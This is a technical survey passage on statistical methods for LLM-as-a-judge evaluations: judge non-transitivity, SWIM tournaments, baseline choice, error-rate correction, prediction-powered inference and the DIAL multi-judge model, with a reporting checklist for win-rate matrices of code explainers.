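Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, which include some coding problems. The judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared the answers of 20 models, seeing each pair twice in each order. The researchers read the judge's preference from the probabilities it gave to the two answers, averaged the four results, and counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

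The first analysis covered four sets of three models. The table shows the share of instructions on which the judge's three preferences were inconsistent, including full cycles and milder conflicts, such as preferring A to B and B to C but declaring A and C equal.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Large gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| First well ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
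| First two close, third well behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo's preferences conflicted most often when the models being compared were close, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's conflicted about equally often regardless of how close the models were. Most of the conflicts involved ties. Without the tie zone, the highest conflict rate was 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and 2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

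A judge's preferences can be transitive without being accurate, so the low figure for GPT-3.5-Turbo does not show that it judged well. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer text never produces a cycle, because lengths form a ranking. Xu and colleagues suspect that other biases, such as a preference for length, decided GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts once swapping had cancelled the effect of order.

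Position bias accounted for most of GPT-4-Turbo's conflicts among the three close models. On 217 of the 805 instructions, it kept all three preferences when the answers were swapped, and only one of these instructions produced a conflict. The other 588 instructions produced 67 conflicts. Xu and colleagues argue that position bias is not the only cause, since conflicts also occur where order had no effect, but among these three models that happened on only one instruction.

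Judging each pair in both orders, rather than once in random order, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's conflicts by 17 to 44%. It slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's conflicts, because averaging opposite verdicts produced many ties.

A change to the prompt that reduces position bias can make the judge's preferences less transitive. Asking the judge to reason before answering raised the number of instructions on which order had no effect from 217 to 301, but it also raised the number with conflicts from 68 to 153. A checklist of yes-or-no questions without reasoning lowered the number with conflicts slightly, from 68 to 64. Combining reasoning, a checklist and the option of a tie produced conflicts on the most instructions, 193.

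Conflicts on single instructions largely averaged out over the whole set, and the full matrix of 20 models contained no cycle. A cycle did appear when the researchers judged each pair with a single call in random order: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Cycles between whole systems seem to be rare when each comparison is done carefully.

Newer judges are not clearly more transitive. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to general questions, not on code explanations, and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

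### Round-robin and SWIM tournaments

Even without cycles, the ranking depended on the baseline, the model a benchmark compares all the others against. AlpacaEval normally uses GPT-4-Turbo. Xu and colleagues made 20 rankings, using each model as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all of them. On average, two rankings put 61% of the models in the same position. Two models of similar quality can trade places by chance, so non-transitive preferences don't explain all of this instability.

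Their alternative is a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every pair of models and a Bradley–Terry fit gives the ranking. They compared the results with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena using Kendall's correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models are in the same order in both rankings.

| Method | Raw preferences | Length-controlled preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 63.2% | 82.1% |
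| Round-robin | 68.4% | 86.3% |

With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so the round-robin put five more pairs in the human order than the fixed baseline did on raw preferences, and four more after length control. Length control alone added about 18 pairs to the fixed-baseline result, so in this test correcting for length mattered much more than replacing the baseline. Because the matrix was complete, ranking the models by average win rate would have produced the same order as the Bradley–Terry fit. The gain from the round-robin therefore came from the wider range of opponents.

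A round-robin of 20 models takes 190 pairings, while a fixed baseline from among them takes 19. To save calls, Xu and colleagues designed a tournament called SWIM (Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking), which adds models to the ranking one at a time:

1. The new model meets a randomly chosen opponent from the ranking.
2. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the new model a provisional strength.
3. It then meets the opponent closest to it in strength that it has not yet met.
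4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the new model has met about log₂ M opponents, where M is the number of models already ranked.

SWIM works like a binary search, because each result narrows the range of positions where the new model could rank. By this rule, 20 models need 65 pairings. Ten explainers need 22, so judging 200 functions in both orders takes 8,800 calls instead of the 18,000 needed for a full round-robin. SWIM's rankings agreed with the human ranking almost as well as the full round-robin's did. However, SWIM leaves most of the matrix empty, so there are fewer chances to notice a cycle.

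### Choosing a baseline

Comparing each explainer with a fixed baseline takes fewer comparisons than testing every pair, but it does little to distinguish the explainers if the baseline is much better or much worse than they are. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, and a very strong baseline beats B on 95% of functions. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, A will beat the baseline on 7.3% of functions and B on 5%. With 200 functions, the 2.3-point gap has a margin of error of about 4.7 points, so using the baseline would probably not reveal the difference, while comparing A and B directly usually would.

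Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured this effect with 22 models and five open judges on 750 prompts, 500 of them hard questions on subjects such as software engineering and mathematics. They compared every pair of models, making more than 850,000 comparisons, and checked how well a ranking based on a single baseline reproduced the ranking from all pairs. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, Kendall's correlation between the two rankings was 0.96 when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, and 0.82 when it was o3, the strongest. Very weak baselines also reproduced the full ranking poorly.

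On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so the verdicts on those prompts did not distinguish between the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for a pair of models if the two models get different verdicts against the baseline. The share of informative prompts was 45% with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3 Mini, the best baseline by this measure.

By their calculation, a one-sided test needs 617 informative prompts to detect a 55–45 split. Because only some prompts are informative, that means 1,012 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the baseline and 1,372 with o3, more than the benchmark contains.

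Comparing all pairs did not bring the ranking much closer to human opinion than using a single baseline did on average. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the all-pairs ranking had a correlation of 0.50 with the Chatbot Arena ranking. The single-baseline rankings averaged 0.48 and ranged from 0.32 with o3 as the baseline to 0.58 with Qwen3 32B. A bad baseline lowered the correlation considerably, but more comparisons by the same judge could not correct the differences between its judgments and people's.

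For three explainers or fewer, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs, since this takes no more comparisons than pairing each explainer with an outside baseline. When testing whether a new method improves on an existing one, the existing method is the natural baseline. For ranking more than three explainers, they recommend a baseline from the middle of the ranking. Even a trial with ten prompts reliably identified the least informative baselines.

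*BigCodeArena* (2025) introduces AutoCodeArena, which applies the fixed-baseline design to code. The benchmark has 600 programming requests, drawn from about 4,700 conversations in which people had compared two models' programs, with the same mix of six topics. Each model under test writes a program for every request. The system runs the program and shows the code and the result to the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judge compares each program with one by GPT-4.1, which has a win rate of 50% by definition. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the scores, and repeated resampling of the comparisons gives the confidence intervals. GPT-5 came first by a wide margin.

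Two of these choices follow good practice. GPT-4.1 was an informative baseline because it turned out to rank near the middle, and the researchers left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the ranking because it was the judge. But they ranked other Claude models, so self-preference may have contributed to the good results of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

When each model is compared only with a single baseline, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the models in the same order as their win rates. Each model's fitted strength is the log-odds of its win rate against the baseline, so the fit can match any set of results. This design therefore cannot reveal a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

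The confidence intervals also don't account for the judge's mistakes. In a related test in *BigCodeArena*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's votes on 53.9% of program pairs when it saw only the code and 62.2% when it also saw the results of running the programs. Guessing would give 33%. A similar benchmark for code explanations could show the judge the output of a few test runs of the original function.

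### Errors that more functions do not remove

Confidence intervals describe the chance involved in choosing functions, not errors by the judge. Suppose people prefer A's explanation on 70% of functions, and the judge agrees with them 80% of the time, whichever text they prefer. The judge then gives A 80% of the functions on which people prefer A and 20% of the others:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

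The expected win rate is 62%, while the true rate is 70%. With 10,000 functions, the interval would be 62% plus or minus 1 point, which excludes the true rate. Random mistakes of this kind move every cell towards 50% but don't change which of two explainers ranks higher.

Systematic mistakes by the judge can create a difference where none exists. If A and B are equally good, A always writes more, and the judge picks the longer of two equally good texts 60% of the time, A has a 60% win rate. A larger sample only makes this false result look more certain. Length control can remove a bias the researcher already suspects, but detecting and measuring an unknown one requires human votes on some of the pairs.

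### Adjusting for the judge's error rates

The oldest correction comes from medical screening, where a test with known error rates can still give a good estimate of how common a disease is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to language-model judges. People first vote on a sample of pairs. From these votes the researcher calculates two rates:

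- q₁, the share of pairs on which people prefer A that the judge also gives to A
- q₀, the share of pairs on which people prefer B that the judge also gives to B

If p is the judge's win rate for A over all the functions, then

corrected win rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.6 = 70%. The formula applies only to comparisons with a winner, and it works only if the human votes are right or at least represent the opinion the researcher wants to measure.

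The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. A denominator near 0 magnifies sampling errors in p, q₀ and q₁, so the human sample limits how precise the correction can be. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for all three errors.

A test of the method on Chatbot Arena used six chat models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Each of 100 trials used a random 10% of the human votes to estimate the error rates and the rest to check the result. The uncorrected win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95 to 99% of the time, but they were wide, at plus or minus 9 to 13 percentage points.

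For all seven judges tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, the corrected estimate was less precise than a simple average of the same number of human votes, because none of the judges was accurate enough on these comparisons. Under the condition that Lee and colleagues derive, a judge with equal error rates would need an accuracy of at least 85.4%, even with unlimited functions to judge.

### Prediction-powered inference

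A second method starts from the human votes and uses the judge only to refine them. In prediction-powered inference,

estimate = human win rate on the sample + λ × (judge's win rate on all other functions − judge's win rate on the sample)

Suppose people vote on 200 randomly chosen functions and prefer A on 66% of them. The judge prefers A on 60% of the same functions and on 62% of the others. The sample was apparently a little unfavourable to A, so the estimate of how often people prefer A rises by the two-point difference multiplied by a weight λ. If λ is one half, the estimate becomes 67%. The researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to people's gets a weight near zero.

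The next table compares the expected margins of error when the true win rate is 70%, the judge is right 80% of the time, people have voted on 200 pairs and the judge has also compared 1,000 others.

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | 62% | ± 3.0 |
| Human votes alone | 70% | ± 6.4 |
| Error-rate adjustment | 70% | ± 10.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 70% | ± 5.4 |

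The uncorrected win rate has the narrowest margin but is the only wrong estimate. Prediction-powered inference improves on human votes alone by about as much as collecting 36% more votes would. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) found similar gains in practice. It used the method to estimate Bradley–Terry strengths for 20 models on Chatbot Arena, and adding the judges' verdicts was equivalent to having 20 to 35% more human votes, depending on the judge. Using a judge of this quality reduces the number of human votes needed, but some are still necessary.

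A ranking can show the remaining uncertainty by giving each model a set of possible ranks, such as "second to fourth". *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) does this from win rates, without assuming that preferences are transitive. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses Bradley–Terry strengths, but its intervals remain valid for the best-fitting strengths even when people's preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Even if the intervals are correct, the best-fitting strengths can still describe the matrix badly, as with the cycle of A, B and C.

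### When a correction makes things worse

The two corrections rest on different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference needs human votes on a representative sample of the same comparison. Error-rate adjustment allows the share of pairs that A wins to differ between the sample and the main study, but the judge's error rates must be the same in both. Error rates estimated from human votes on A against B can therefore be reused for another cell only if the judge has the same error rates there.

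*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that estimates based on a judge's marks can be badly wrong. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known solutions. The table shows the estimated accuracy difference in percentage points (Gemma minus Qwen) with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
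| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Error-rate adjustment, shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Error-rate adjustment, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the uncorrected marks and the adjustment with shared error rates both put the wrong model ahead, with intervals that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's (q₀ + q₁ − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen), so one set of error rates could not describe both. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confident mistake, but the interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to show which model was better. Prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead but overstated the difference threefold.

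These are marks for single answers rather than preferences, but Fiedler points out that the same formula applies to win rates. Error rates could easily differ between the cells of a matrix of explainers. A judge that favours length will make different mistakes when A writes twice as much as B than when A and C write the same amount. Each cell therefore needs its own human votes, at least enough to check that the rates are similar. Three explainers need three such samples and ten need 45, which is a strong reason to choose a few comparisons in advance.

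### Combining many judges with few votes

*DIAL*, published in September 2026, tries to reduce the number of votes by borrowing information from a panel of judges. Each judge gets its own Bradley–Terry strengths and its own order effect, b:

log-odds that the judge prefers i to j = sᵢ − sⱼ + b if i comes first, or sᵢ − sⱼ − b if i comes second

The model assumes that each judge has one fixed order effect and subtracts it, as in the correction by Zhang and colleagues. This avoids the pull towards 50% that comes from averaging the two orders. For example, with an order effect of 1, a judge whose strengths imply win rates of 60% and 69% would produce averages of 58% and 66%, and the model would recover the original figures.

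DIAL then looks for a pattern of strengths that the judges share, and assumes that people's preferences follow it. In the simplest version, the human votes determine only one number, which measures how strongly people's preferences follow this pattern. With 20 explainers, votes alone would have to determine 19 separate differences in strength. If the assumption holds, the expected error from limited human votes is about 19 times smaller than with votes alone.

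In this version, human votes can strengthen, weaken or reverse the judges' order but not rearrange it, so more votes cannot repair a ranking that needs any other change. If all the judges prefer long explanations, for example, that preference would stay in the result. An adaptive version therefore also lets the votes change the judges' shared pattern. It chooses how much weight to give the judges by estimating how well each weight predicts a human vote left out of the fit.

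The researchers tested both versions with 21 judges and more than 410,000 verdicts on three sets of general chat comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, both versions needed few votes to produce rankings close to the human one, whereas fewer than 800 votes alone were not always enough to produce a ranking. When the researchers limited the judges to 2,000 verdicts, adding votes improved the adaptive version but hardly improved the simple one. DIAL also remained stable when 95% of the pairs appeared in one order only, which badly distorted a ranking from pooled verdicts. It is not known whether judges' consensus is as close to people's preferences for code explanations.

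### What a report of a matrix should state

To interpret a win-rate matrix, a reader needs information that its cells do not contain. Fiedler's checklist for evaluations with a language-model judge covers the correction, the human sample, the confidence intervals and the judge's error rates, but a matrix of code explainers requires a longer list.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Source, language and length of the code, and how the researcher selected it | The win rate applies to code of that kind |
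| Instructions to the explainers, number of explanations per function and average length | Differences may come from the instructions, chance or length |
| Exact version of the judge, its full prompt and any relation to the explainers | Another judge or prompt may give another matrix |
| For each pair, the numbers of wins, losses, ties and order-dependent results | Readers can apply their own tie rule and see how consistent the judge was |
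| Confidence interval for each cell, the unit of sampling and the number of cells tested | A striking cell may be due to chance |
| Baseline or all pairs, and the largest gap between fitted and observed win rates | A ranking can hide a cycle or depend on the opponent |
| Who voted on the human sample, how many pairs they saw, and q₀ and q₁ for each comparison | The judge may make different mistakes with different explainers |
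| Whether the win rates are raw or corrected, and by which method | A raw win rate measures the judge's preference, not people's |

If the human sample shows that q₀ + q₁ is barely above 1, Fiedler advises weakening the claim rather than looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.
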